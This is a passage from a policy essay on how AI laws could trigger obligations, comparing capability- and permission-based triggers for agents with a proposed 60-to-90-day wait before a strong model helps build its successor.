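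A better objection is that developers could evade the trigger. An agent with a web browser and a saved card can already buy things, so its developer could add payments without announcing a payment feature. The trigger would have to depend on what the agent can do without asking, whatever the developer calls it. This is harder to define than a number of training operations, but in one respect easier for outsiders to verify. An inspector can open an account, tell the agent to buy a book and see whether it asks first, but would need the company's records to check how much computation was used in training.

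A lawmaker could keep using computing power and revenue to decide which companies have duties, and use new permissions to decide when those companies must reassess. This doesn't require a new law. A large developer can include new permissions in its framework's definition of a substantial modification, and the state laws would then require it to follow that definition. From 2028, independent auditors in Illinois will check each year whether large developers comply, and they could check whether a developer applied its definition when it launched an agent.

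That arrangement would still miss small companies and open harnesses. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as another possible threshold. It would cover a popular agent built on a rented model, but for an open harness like OpenClaw it would identify a large risk and no company that could reduce it.

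### A wait before the next model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different trigger in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law for leading developers that would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the law would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

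The wait depends on what a model is allowed to do inside the company, and it would apply even if the company never released the model. In effect, it withholds a permission from an agent for a fixed time. State law already requires large developers to describe how they decide whether to use a model extensively inside the company. The proposal would add a minimum wait before one particular use, and outside evaluators could use that time to look for problems.

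How much the delay would slow a company depends on how often it makes a large advance. A company that trained a much stronger model every six months would be without its best model's help for a third to a half of the time. Its staff could keep using the previous model, so progress would slow by less than that. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Large companies can absorb a delay more easily than small ones, but the wait would fall on whichever company had just built the strongest model.

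Deciding what counts as help is harder. An agent that designs the next training run is helping to build a model, but one that repairs a test, sorts experimental results or answers an engineer's question may also be helping. Banning all of these would come close to banning use of the model at work. A narrower ban would need a list of tools and actions that the agent may not use during the wait, and software to check each step, so even this rule, which starts with a new model, would need permissions to work.
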